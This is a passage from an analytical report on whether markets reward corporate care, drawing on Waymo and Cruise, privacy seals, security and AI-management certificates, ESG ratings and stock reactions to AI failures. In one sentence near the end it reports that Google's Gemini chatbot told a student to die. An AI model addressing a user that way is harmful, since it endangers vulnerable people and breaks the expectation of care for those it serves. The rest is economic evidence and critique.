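Alphabet's money is the most obvious alternative explanation for Waymo's survival. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo's own loss is uncertain because the division includes other businesses. At that rate, the division would lose as much in 15 months as GM spent on Cruise in eight years. Argo AI avoided a scandal but still closed when its owners stopped funding it. A careful company with poorer owners than Waymo's might have closed too.

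Waymo also started four years before Cruise and six before Uber. This gave it more time to test, which may be why it was able to expand slowly. Its technology may be better too. Better technology is hard to distinguish from safety in a driverless car, because software that recognises a pedestrian sooner makes the car both safer and more useful. The two are easier to separate in a chatbot, which can be excellent at writing code and still be dangerous.

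Prices provide a little direct evidence that riders reward safety. In the spring of 2025, Obi, a company that compares taxi fares, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, against $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Some riders may pay the extra for safety, but others want privacy, a smoother ride or the novelty. These fares also compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show how much more riders would pay for a careful robotaxi service than for a less careful one on the same streets.

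The cost of caution is easier to estimate for Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July 2026. Hubbard's figures imply that Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, down from a peak of 330,400 in April. If the pause caused the whole drop, Waymo lost about 375,000 rides over those two months, or $7.5 million at $20 a ride. That is less than half a percent of what Alphabet's division lost in the quarter. Such a precaution is cheap for Waymo but might not be for a start-up that needed to show investors growth every month.

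Investors who value Waymo at $126 billion clearly expect large profits eventually, but its safety has not yet earned enough to cover its costs. With so few companies to compare, nobody can say how much of Waymo's lead comes from caution. Permits probably matter a good deal, because they allowed Waymo to benefit from Cruise's failure. In August 2026 the utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 Californian counties.

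### Whether Cruise's accident helped Waymo

The accident removed Waymo's only large competitor in San Francisco. Waymo was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week across its cities by May 2024 and 100,000 by August. Some of that growth must have come from former Cruise riders, but Waymo was also adding cars and opening in Los Angeles, and nobody measured how many riders switched.

It also made officials and the public warier of all driverless cars. In February 2024 the utilities commission paused its review of Waymo's plan to expand into Los Angeles and the towns south of San Francisco, where local officials had objected. It approved the plan on 1 March. The delay may have been partly due to Cruise, but it was short.

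On balance, the accident probably helped Waymo. Bosch and colleagues found that close competitors also tended to gain after air crashes. But Waymo gained mainly because California stopped Cruise's cars and GM then stopped funding them. If Cruise had kept its permits, riders would have chosen between the two companies, and there is little evidence of how many would have left Cruise over an accident that hurt a pedestrian.

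## Privacy seals and security certificates

Before the accident in October 2023, a passenger in San Francisco had no easy way to tell whether Cruise or Waymo was the more careful company. Shoppers on an unfamiliar website have a similar problem. Since the late 1990s, various outside organisations have sold trust marks, which are seals or certificates that vouch for a company's privacy, security or safety practice. If customers prefer companies that have a trust mark, and careful companies are the ones that get it, then companies will benefit from being careful before anything goes wrong. Customers seem to respond to trust marks, but the best-known privacy seal went disproportionately to websites that didn't deserve it.

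### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

TRUSTe, an American organisation founded in 1997, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal, which they displayed where customers registered or paid. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe relied mostly on what the sites reported about themselves and on complaints from users. The FTC nevertheless endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

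Edelman took a list of more than 500,000 popular websites from a large American internet provider and looked up which of them had a seal. To assess how the sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

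| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

If TRUSTe's 924 sites had been untrustworthy at the same rate as uncertified sites, there would have been about 23 untrustworthy ones. There were 50, a difference that chance can't explain. But TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test than a site with a few pages of text. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant, at roughly 7% for certified sites and 5% for uncertified ones, based on the published estimates.

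BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organisations that handle complaints about local businesses. An applicant for its privacy seal had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, and staff evaluated each application in detail. The low share of bad sites fits this stricter approach, but the sample is small. A group of 287 ordinary sites would include about seven bad ones on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time by chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate has the opposite sign, although Edelman writes that the advantage holds there too.

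Checking applicants properly was also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman was writing, and it then closed the programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's separate reliability seal had lighter checks and about 50,000 members, whom Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy.

### TRUSTe's defence and the missed checks

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to get a certificate and that all the others had to change something first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was sometimes too quick to call a site untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe preferred to give companies the benefit of the doubt.

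TRUSTe's objection to the measure was reasonable, because its seal only required a site to tell users what it did with their data and give them a choice. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered free gifts to people who completed a series of promotions, and one address entered there received 485 emails a week. But few shoppers would have known that the seal allowed this.

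Edelman named four certified sites as examples. TRUSTe answered that two of them, including Maxmoolah, were no longer members and that its website had listed a third by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for more than 13 months and that some mistaken listings had lasted 17 months or longer.

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe responded that these were less than 10% of the annual checks it made in those years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. TRUSTe had also let websites call it a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing.

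In its final order, the FTC (2015) required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, and barred it from misrepresenting how it certified companies. A seal company earns a fee for every site it approves and nothing for those it rejects, and a penalty this small does little to weaken the incentive to approve.

### Why a weak seal attracts the wrong firms

Adverse selection here means that less trustworthy firms seek a weakly checked trust mark because they gain the most from it. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and brings any shop 1,000 extra customers. An honest shop makes $4 from each customer, so the extra customers would bring it $4,000, which is less than the price of the seal, and it doesn't buy one. A second shop makes the same $4 but also secretly sells each customer's email address for $5. The extra customers would bring it $9,000, so it buys the seal. Customers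 who look for the seal will then find only the shop that sells their addresses.

Suppose instead that an auditor makes sure certified shops don't sell customers' addresses. Customers learn to rely on the seal, which now brings a shop 2,000 extra customers. The honest shop would gain $8,000 from them, so it pays the $5,000 for the seal. The dishonest shop would have to stop selling all addresses. If it already has 2,000 customers, it would lose $10,000 a year by no longer selling theirs, which is more than the new customers would bring in. It therefore doesn't seek certification, and customers can tell from the seal which shop is honest.

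For a seal to be good news about a website, trustworthy sites have to be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew nothing about a site on the list should have put the chance that it was trustworthy at 97.5%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance after seeing the seal:

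P(trustworthy given seal) = P(seal given trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(seal)

= 0.1693% × 97.51% ÷ 0.1745% = 94.6%

The seal should therefore have made the shopper slightly more suspicious, although nearly 19 in 20 certified sites were still trustworthy.

If shoppers had known this, they would have ignored the seal and websites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that many shoppers learn slowly, so later members could profit from the reputation of earlier ones. TRUSTe's first members were well-regarded companies that wanted to head off regulation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman had to judge the earlier members by how their sites behaved years later. The count would miss any dishonest site that had closed by then, which would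 make the early years look better than they were.

In a content analysis, Karimov and Brengman found that online retailers with weaker reputations invested more in seals. This is consistent with adverse selection, but it could also be because honest new shops have weak reputations and need seals more than famous shops do.

### Whether seals increase sales

Trust-mark companies still promote their products with surveys. TrustedSite's *The State of Ecommerce Trust in 2026* (2026), for instance, reports that 88% of shoppers were concerned about the misuse of AI in online shopping. Surveys like this show what people worry about but not what they buy. In earlier laboratory studies, students and other volunteers made imaginary purchases. Some of these studies found that seals had an effect, and others found none.

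Experiments with real purchases are more informative. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) studied 9,098 visits to one online retailer. A large seal company had randomly chosen which visitors saw its seal, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Visitors who saw the seal were more likely to buy.

Özpolat (2011), in *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, analysed a much larger experiment of the same kind, which covered 288,169 shopping carts at 493 online retailers between January and October 2007. Shoppers completed 25.1% of the carts when the seal was visible and 23.3% when it was hidden, or about 7.5% more purchases with the seal. Özpolat also estimates that a typical retailer would gain about 11% in revenue, but this figure comes from a statistical model and is less direct evidence than the comparison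 of the two groups.

Small retailers gained most from the seal. In Özpolat's model, it raised the ratio of completed to abandoned carts by about a third for a retailer with almost no sales, but made no difference for one with $3.2 million in sales during the study. The seal also helped most with new customers, and its effect disappeared once a customer had made about four purchases from the same shop.

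*Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) reports from the same experiments that displaying more than two seals could reduce sales. This finding is less certain than the effect of the seal itself, because the retailers chose how many other seals to display. Shops with many seals may have had other problems that drove customers away.

All these retailers had passed the seal company's checks, so the experiments don't show whether a dishonest shop would have gained as much from a seal. It would probably have gained about as much until it was caught, because shoppers can't see how a shop handles their data and a dishonest shop's seal looks just like an honest one's. Some seal companies also guarantee purchases, and if this one did, some shoppers may have been responding to the guarantee.

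A marketplace can base its trust mark on how sellers have behaved. eBay gives a "top-rated seller" badge to sellers who meet its standards, which it judges from its records and customers' ratings of delivery and communication. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared listings of the same item by the same British seller at the same price, with and without the badge. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%. For an item costing £14, buyers would pay about 89p more to a seller with the badge. In the first year, certified sellers earned about £1,110 more each.

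The badge was worth roughly 50% more in product categories where few sellers had it than in those where many did. When more sellers in a category earned it, other sellers lost business, especially those who already had the badge. Some of the reward is therefore business taken from rivals, and it shrinks as more of them earn the badge. The badge certifies prompt delivery and accurate descriptions, which benefit the buyer directly, so eBay's results are weak evidence on whether buyers would pay a seller to protect anyone else.

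### Paying more for privacy

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) had shoppers at Carnegie Mellon University choose between a lower price and better privacy. They gave each participant $45 to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy from real websites. Participants used their own credit cards and kept the change.

Participants searched for the products with a search engine that could rate each shop's privacy policy with up to four green boxes. One group saw the privacy ratings, and another saw no ratings. A third group saw the same boxes but learned that they measured how accessible a website was to people with impaired vision. The cheapest shop had no privacy rating, and the next three had better ratings the more they charged.

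Participants who saw privacy ratings paid on average 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the sex toy than those who saw no ratings. Each product cost about $15, so the difference was around 4%. Participants who saw accessibility ratings paid only about 5 cents more than those who saw no ratings, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, so people were evidently responding to the privacy information and not to the green boxes.

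The difference in where people shopped was even clearer in the published version of the study. Among those who saw privacy ratings, 47.4% bought the batteries from the shop with the best rating, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no ratings, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011). For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3% and 0%.

The experiment was small, with 16 people planned for each group, and Tsai and colleagues excluded about an eighth of volunteers, those who cared least about privacy. The best-rated shops charged at most about 10% more than the cheapest, so the experiment didn't test whether people would pay an extra $5 for privacy. At these prices, a shop that could sell a customer's details for $1 would lose money by protecting them unless doing so also attracted more customers.

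Unlike a seal, the ratings covered every shop with a machine-readable privacy policy, including those that would have preferred not to be rated. A seal appears only on the sites of companies that applied and passed, so a shopper can't tell whether a site without one failed the checks or never applied. But the ratings, like TRUSTe's seal, measured only what a shop promised and not whether it kept its promises.

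### Security certificates and share prices

Corporate customers often ask suppliers for a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Podrecca describes it as the fourth most widespread certification from the standards body ISO. By 2017, 39,501 organisations had one. The standard has covered 114 safeguards, from controlling who can use a system to supervising suppliers. An accredited outside auditor issues the certificate, visits every year and repeats the full audit every three years.

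Event studies disagree about whether investors value security certification. Deane and colleagues studied 111 announcements by companies in the United States and found that their shares rose. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, studied 76 awards to companies in many countries and found that shares fell. They did not expect the fall, because they also found gains after 145 awards under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers only basic precautions such as firewalls and software updates.

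| Study | Certificate | Awards | Days | Average CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and colleagues | ISO/IEC 27001 | 111 | 2 | +0.72% |
| Malliouris and Simpson | ISO/IEC 27001 | 76 | 5 | about −0.7% |
| Malliouris and Simpson | Cyber Essentials | 145 | 5 | +0.75% |

The −0.7% follows from the averages that Malliouris and Simpson give for Cyber Essentials and for both certificates combined.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different dates. Deane and colleagues used the day the news appeared in outlets such as Reuters. A company can choose that day, and may publish other good news with it. Malliouris and Simpson used the date on the certificate, which investors may not have noticed. Most of their ISO/IEC 27001 awards went to subsidiaries, whose certificates should matter even less to the parent company's value.

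One of the study's examples shows that some of these price movements have little to do with certificates. Shares in the outsourcing company Capita had a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of 4.1% over the six trading days around 6 December 2017, when a subsidiary renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate. Renewing a basic certificate is very unlikely to have made the whole company worth 4% more. A few large movements like this can produce the average gain. Only 54.5% of the Cyber Essentials awards had a positive CAR, which is not significantly different from half.

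Even if the gain is real, it may not be a reward for security. Many British government departments buy only from suppliers with a Cyber Essentials certificate, so the certificate gives a company access to contracts, much as a permit gave Waymo access to passengers. Malliouris and Simpson also cite research that found that share prices rose after security investments that a company could exploit commercially, and fell after investments meant only to improve its own security.

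### Companies that choose to be certified

Self-selection is a more serious problem, particularly for studies that follow companies over several years. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do already differ from the rest. A software company that plans to sell to banks will probably get certified because banks require it. Suppose its sales would grow by 10% without the certificate and 11% with it, while sales at uncertified companies grow by 5%. Comparing the company with uncertified ones would suggest that the certificate added six percentage points of growth, when it added only one.

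The bias can also make a certificate look harmful. Malliouris and Simpson cite evidence that companies are more likely to invest in security in the year after a breach. If certified companies then lose customers because of the breach, the loss will look like an effect of the certificate when they are compared with uncertified companies. Investors may also suspect that a company seeking certification has had a breach it hasn't disclosed, which is one possible reason for the fall after ISO/IEC 27001 awards.

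The evidence on privacy seals is much stronger than the evidence on security certificates, even though the certificates involve more thorough checks. A website can show its seal to a random half of its visitors, but nobody can hide an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from a random half of a company's corporate customers. Researchers can instead match each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size and profitability, though they can't match companies on plans or breaches that outsiders don't know about.

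### Device labels and ISO/IEC 42001

Governments have started their own trust marks for internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. Singapore introduced a label with four levels in 2020. At the lowest level, manufacturers mainly declare that they meet basic requirements, such as not giving every device the same password, while at the highest, an independent laboratory tries to break into the device. The United States launched a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in January 2025.

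A label with levels gives buyers more information than a seal that every member shares, but its lowest level relies on manufacturers' own claims, as TRUSTe's seal largely did. Britain instead made some basic precautions compulsory in April 2024, including a ban on common default passwords. A legal minimum doesn't reward the most careful manufacturers, but it covers careless ones that wouldn't apply for a label.

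For AI, the nearest equivalent to ISO/IEC 27001 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks and the possible effects on people and society, and keep checking that its procedures work. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Google and Microsoft also have certificates covering some of their AI products.

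An auditor checks whether the company has these procedures and follows them. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, and the auditor doesn't test whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Two developers could therefore both pass even if one accepts much greater risks. The company also chooses which products the certificate covers. The certificate differs in these respects from the public grades that outside groups give AI developers, whether or not the developers want them.

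There seems to be no good estimate of what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth to a developer. Amazon is too large for its share price to show the effect. Anthropic had no share price when it got its certificate, and its sales were already growing fast for other reasons. The most likely benefit is that corporate buyers who require a certificate will consider the company. But if enough buyers require one, every large developer will get certified, and the certificate will no longer give a careful developer an advantage.

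## Long-run returns of companies rated responsible

Rating agencies grade companies on responsibility whether or not the companies ask, unlike certificates, which companies choose to buy. The ratings usually cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and some go back to the early 1990s, so researchers can follow well-rated and badly rated companies for years and test whether careful firms do better than their rivals. Two famous studies found that they do, but neither result held up well when other researchers checked it. The largest recent study found almost no relation between ratings and share returns.

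### Share price, return and profit

A company can "outperform" by earning more profit, by having a higher share price, or by giving its shareholders a higher return. Suppose a company earns $5 a share every year and pays it all to shareholders. If investors want a 5% annual return, they will pay $5 ÷ 0.05 = $100 a share. If they come to prefer responsible companies and will accept 4% from this one, the price rises to $5 ÷ 0.04 = $125, even though the company's profit hasn't changed. Investors who already owned the shares earn 30% that year, from the $25 gain and the $5 payment, while those who buy afterwards earn only 4% a year.

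The company still benefits from the higher price. To raise $1 billion, it now has to sell 8 million new shares instead of 10 million.

Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2022), in *Dissecting green returns*, argue that shares in environmentally friendly American companies did better than those of polluters because concern about the climate grew faster than investors had expected. In the 2021 version of the paper, they found that this advantage disappeared once they removed the effect of the growing concern. They expect green shares to return less than polluters' shares in future. German green bonds similarly yielded less than otherwise similar conventional bonds, but their holders did better for a time because the difference in yields widened. A preference for safe companies could have the same effect, so a few years of high returns may be a reason to expect lower ones later.

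Like event studies, studies of long-run returns miss any reward for care that is already in the share price. Suppose safety work raises a company's yearly profit from $5 to $6 a share and investors know it. At a required return of 5%, the shares cost $120 instead of $100, and a new buyer earns the same 5% as before. Shares in careful companies return more only if investors underestimate what care is worth, or if a later event raises the price.

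### What alpha measures

To build a responsibility portfolio, a researcher ranks companies by their ratings, puts the top fifth in one portfolio and the bottom fifth in another, and ranks them again every year. The two portfolios may differ in risk as well as responsibility, so the researcher fits an extended version of the market model to their monthly returns:

portfolio return − safe rate = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value

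The safe rate is the interest on short-term government debt, and "market" is the stock market's return above that rate. "Size" is the return of small companies minus that of large ones, and "value" is the return of shares that are cheap relative to book value minus that of expensive ones. The b's are again sensitivities, and alpha is the average return that these three factors don't explain. In an invented example, the market returns 6% a year above the safe rate, small companies beat large ones by 2%, and cheap shares beat expensive ones by 3%.

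| | Top fifth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Return above the safe rate | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Explained by the market | 1.2 × 6% = 7.2% | 1.0 × 6% = 6.0% |
| Explained by size | 0.5 × 2% = 1.0% | 0.25 × 2% = 0.5% |
| Explained by value | −0.4 × 3% = −1.2% | 0 × 3% = 0.0% |
| Alpha | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The top fifth returned three percentage points more. Half a point of that was compensation for risk, leaving a 2.5-point difference in alpha.

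Even 20 years of data might not be enough to distinguish this difference from chance. If the unexplained part of the gap between the portfolios' returns has a monthly standard deviation of 2%, the difference in alpha has to reach about 3% a year over that period to be statistically significant. For a single company whose unexplained monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, alpha would have to exceed about 21% a year to be detectable in ten years of data, so one company's share price will almost never show whether being careful raised its returns.

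### Issues that matter to the industry

In *Corporate Sustainability*, Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016) thought that earlier studies had mixed results because they gave every issue the same weight in every industry. They used lists from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit that decides which issues are material in each industry, meaning important enough to influence a reasonable investor. Serafeim had served on SASB's Standards Council.

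Khan and colleagues studied 2,396 American companies in 45 industries, using ratings from KLD, which marked the presence or absence of 124 strengths and concerns at each company. They subtracted the material concerns from the material strengths to get a score, and calculated how much it had changed since the previous year. They then used a regression to remove the part of that change predicted by the company's sector and by changes in its size, profitability and other characteristics. Each April they formed new portfolios and held them for a year.

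Companies that had improved most on material issues had an alpha 2.69 to 7.47 percentage points a year higher than those that had improved least. The difference varied with how the companies were weighted and whether the comparison used fifths or tenths of the sample. Improvement on immaterial issues mostly made no difference, although one way of forming the portfolios gave a significant advantage of 3.37 percentage points. Profit margins also grew more at the companies that had improved on material issues.

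Khan and colleagues suggest that investors underestimated these improvements because nobody had yet published a list of material issues. If so, the advantage should shrink now that such lists are public.

However, returns did not rise steadily with the score. Companies in the middle fifth returned about 0.2 percentage points a month less than those in the bottom fifth, though chance could explain this. When Khan and colleagues used the exact score instead of singling out the top fifth, the relation with returns was weak or insignificant.

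### Companies whose scores had not changed

Luca Berchicci and Andrew King reproduced the original estimate in a paper also called *Corporate Sustainability*, but concluded that it was "a statistical artifact". *ESG and Alpha*, an article King co-wrote in Institutional Investor, explains that about 75% of the companies had the same material score as the year before. If improvements and declines were equally common, only about 12.5% of companies improved in a given year, too few to fill the top fifth. The regression would then have determined which unchanged companies filled the remaining places.

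It could do this because the portfolios depended on

adjusted change = actual change − predicted change

Suppose the average score falls by 0.4 in the oil industry and rises by 0.4 in the software industry, and the regression predicts those same changes for an oil company and a software company. If both companies' scores stay the same, the oil company's adjusted change is +0.4 and the software company's is −0.4. The oil company may then enter the top fifth and the software company the bottom fifth, even though neither has become more or less responsible.

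Berchicci and King found that companies in the dirtiest industries tended to get better adjusted scores. When they corrected this, the link between scores and returns vanished. They also tried other models and machine learning without finding a reliable link. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* more cautiously describes the link as weaker and more complicated than people had thought.

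Khan and colleagues checked their result by subtracting the sector's average change instead of the regression's prediction, and still found differences of 5.59% and 3.03%, depending on the weighting. But this check has the same flaw, because a company with an unchanged score still rises in the ranking when its sector's average falls. The finding on profit margins is also doubtful, because it relies on the same portfolios.

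### Sixteen hundred versions of one study

The other famous study is *The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance* (2014), by Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim. They paired 90 American companies that had many sustainability policies with 90 similar companies that had few. Between 1993 and 2010, the first group's shares returned 4.7% a year more than the second's when larger companies were weighted more heavily, and 2.4% more when all companies were weighted equally. Former US vice-president Al Gore was among those who cited the study as evidence that responsible investing pays.

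King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, tried to replicate the study by Eccles and colleagues, who had reported that 88 of their 90 pairs were almost exactly alike on the characteristics used for matching. King couldn't tell exactly which 90 companies they had used, so he drew 400 groups of 90 from 109 candidates and matched each group at four levels of strictness. On average, he could match only nine pairs as closely as Eccles and colleagues had reported.

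None of the 1,600 resulting comparisons showed a significant difference in share returns, though nearly three quarters favoured the responsible companies. The comparisons overlap heavily, so they amount to one modest sample analysed in many ways, and the strictest ones contain too few companies to detect even a large effect. The results don't rule out an advantage of a few per cent a year. The evidence on profit is less favourable to the responsible companies, which had significantly higher accounting returns in ten portfolios and significantly lower ones in 109.

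King also noticed that the original paper called the 2.4% advantage statistically significant at the 10% level, although its figures implied a p-value between 0.17 and 0.39. Eccles and colleagues told the journal they had left out the word "not", and then published an *Erratum* (Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim, 2025).

Another problem was that the sample included only companies that existed throughout the 18 years, which excluded 194 of the 630 in King's version. Companies that survive tend to have done well, so both groups appeared to beat the market, but an investor in 1993 could not have known which companies would still exist in 2010.

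### Seven agencies and 16,368 shares

In *Drawing Up the Bill*, Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) tested whether ratings from seven agencies predicted returns between 2001 and 2020 for 16,368 shares in 48 countries. Their databases included companies that later disappeared.

They found very little evidence that responsibility ratings were related to returns. Returns generally differed by less than 1% a year, and often much less, for companies rated one standard deviation higher. The result was similar across regions and periods, and for companies whose ratings had recently changed. They calculated that their tests would probably have detected a sizable effect in the full sample. The higher returns of green shares that Pástor and colleagues had studied did not appear consistently outside the United States.

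One possible explanation is that the ratings are poor measures. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings was only about 0.5 to 0.6, excluding one agency that measures something different. If two agencies try to measure the same quality and make independent errors, a correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variation in each rating is error, and a true effect of 1.4% a year would look like 1%. Averaging six such ratings would remove most of the error. Alves and colleagues averaged the ratings of six agencies from 2014 onwards and still found no clear relation with returns.

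Averaging ratings from several agencies doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, such as trusting what companies publish about their policies. Institutional Investor reports that some old ratings have changed retroactively to better fit a company's later performance, which could make ratings look more predictive than they were.

Reviews that count studies can give a more favourable impression. In one review of 1,000 studies, nearly 60% found that responsible investments did as well as conventional ones or better, but that figure includes studies that found no difference. Serafeim, who co-wrote both of the famous studies, has said that "there has never been conclusive evidence that socially responsible screens deliver alpha".

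The lack of a relation also means that investors did not, on average, lose money by choosing well-rated companies. We would expect this if share prices already reflected both the costs and the benefits of responsibility.

### Profitable companies can afford care

Even a reliable link between ratings and performance would not show that responsibility caused the performance. A company that has just won a large contract can afford more safety staff, and its rating may improve before the profit from the contract appears in its accounts. The better rating would then predict the profit without having caused it. Measuring the rating first does not solve this, because managers often know about future profits before investors do.

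*Material ESG Alpha* replicates the finding by Khan and colleagues and explains it in a similar way. Companies that were larger, more profitable and slower-growing than others in their sector were more likely to add material strengths and fix material weaknesses. Khan and colleagues adjusted for yearly changes in size and profitability, but this does not fully account for a company having been large and profitable all along.

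The same doubt applies to research on investors who press companies to behave better. Institutional Investor describes a study of such efforts at 613 companies. The study found that 18% of the efforts succeeded and that higher returns followed the successful ones. Companies that expected a good year may have been more willing to agree to what investors asked.

Responsible companies might still benefit by raising money more easily. An influential 2014 study by Cheng and colleagues reported that they could, but King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, concluded that the study's method could not support this finding. Alves and colleagues likewise doubt that investors who rely on ratings have made capital cheaper for well-rated companies.

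### Technology, privacy and product safety

Few of these results are specific to technology companies. Khan and colleagues found significantly higher returns for companies with improving scores in four of their six sectors, including technology. But in the early years a sector had only 50 to 70 companies, or 10 to 14 in each fifth, and the researchers themselves had little confidence in these results. The criticism of their adjusted scores also applies here.

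The ratings also combine privacy and safety with other issues. In technology and communications, 19 of KLD's 124 items were material to at least some industries, so a company could improve its score without protecting its users any better. Alves and colleagues tested the environmental, social and governance grades separately and found that none was consistently related to returns. Agencies usually count privacy and product safety in the social grade, along with issues like working conditions, so these tests could easily miss an effect of privacy or safety alone.

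Boroomand and colleagues came closest to testing privacy alone. They studied annual reports and found that extra attention to privacy lowered a company's market value relative to its assets. A lower valuation does not mean that later buyers of the shares earned less.

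## AI failures at listed companies

Responsibility ratings cover too many issues to isolate the effect of AI, but researchers can measure how a company's shares react when its AI fails. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Shares fell further at small companies than at large ones, and recent failures caused larger losses than earlier ones.

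The growth over time may mean that investors now expect more of a company's profit to depend on AI. But small companies generally adopted AI later than the technology giants, so the later failures may have happened at smaller companies.

### Inaccuracy costs more than unfairness

Song and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Inaccurate AI cost companies the most, followed by unsafe AI, privacy violations and, last, unfairness.

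This order makes sense if investors care mainly about paying customers. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. If the software ranks them badly, the employer hires the wrong people and stops paying for it. If it is mostly accurate but marks down women, the people harmed most are the women it rejects, who were never the software company's customers. Armour and colleagues found the same difference between customers and third parties in British financial misconduct. Some unfairness harms customers too, as when speech recognition fails for people with a certain accent, but that is also a kind of inaccuracy.

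Company size could also explain part of the order. Suppose any failure, whatever its type, costs a small company 2% and a large one 0.2%. If small companies account for 60% of the accuracy failures and 20% of the fairness failures, the average losses are 1.28% and 0.56%, and inaccuracy looks more than twice as costly. The groups are also small. With 30 failures of each type and a standard deviation of 5%, two averages have to differ by about 2.5 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

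If the order is right, a developer that cares only about its share price will correct wrong answers before biased ones. Some of those corrections also prevent harm, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about medicines is safer. But accuracy doesn't prevent misuse, since a more accurate model is more useful to a fraudster.

### Incidents that companies leave out of their filings

American listed companies must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used this rule to investigate which AI harms companies treat as financial risks. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to companies' filings from before and after the incident. For half of these incidents, the company did not mention the relevant type of risk in either filing.

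Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind that occurred when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

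An incident can be expensive and still be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Amazon, so leaving a risk out of disclosures doesn't prove that it costs nothing. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Disclosure has also become much more common since ChatGPT's release, and some of it is routine. The law firm Jones Walker reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies mention damage to their reputation as an AI risk, more than mention any other, but cautions that companies write these passages defensively and often follow their peers.

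Companies rarely tell investors about specific AI incidents, so investors learn about most of them from the press, if at all. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 incidents at 21 companies through the next year's filings. The companies described the specific incident in about four cases (1.3%).

Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. The disclosure may already have lowered the price.

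### Five banks and an average loss of 21%

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report the largest estimate of what AI failures cost in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* They found an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04% across five American financial companies. That loss is about 28 times the average that Maréchal and colleagues found after cyber incidents. At that rate, a bank worth $50 billion would lose $10.5 billion in market value, about twice what Facebook paid the FTC.

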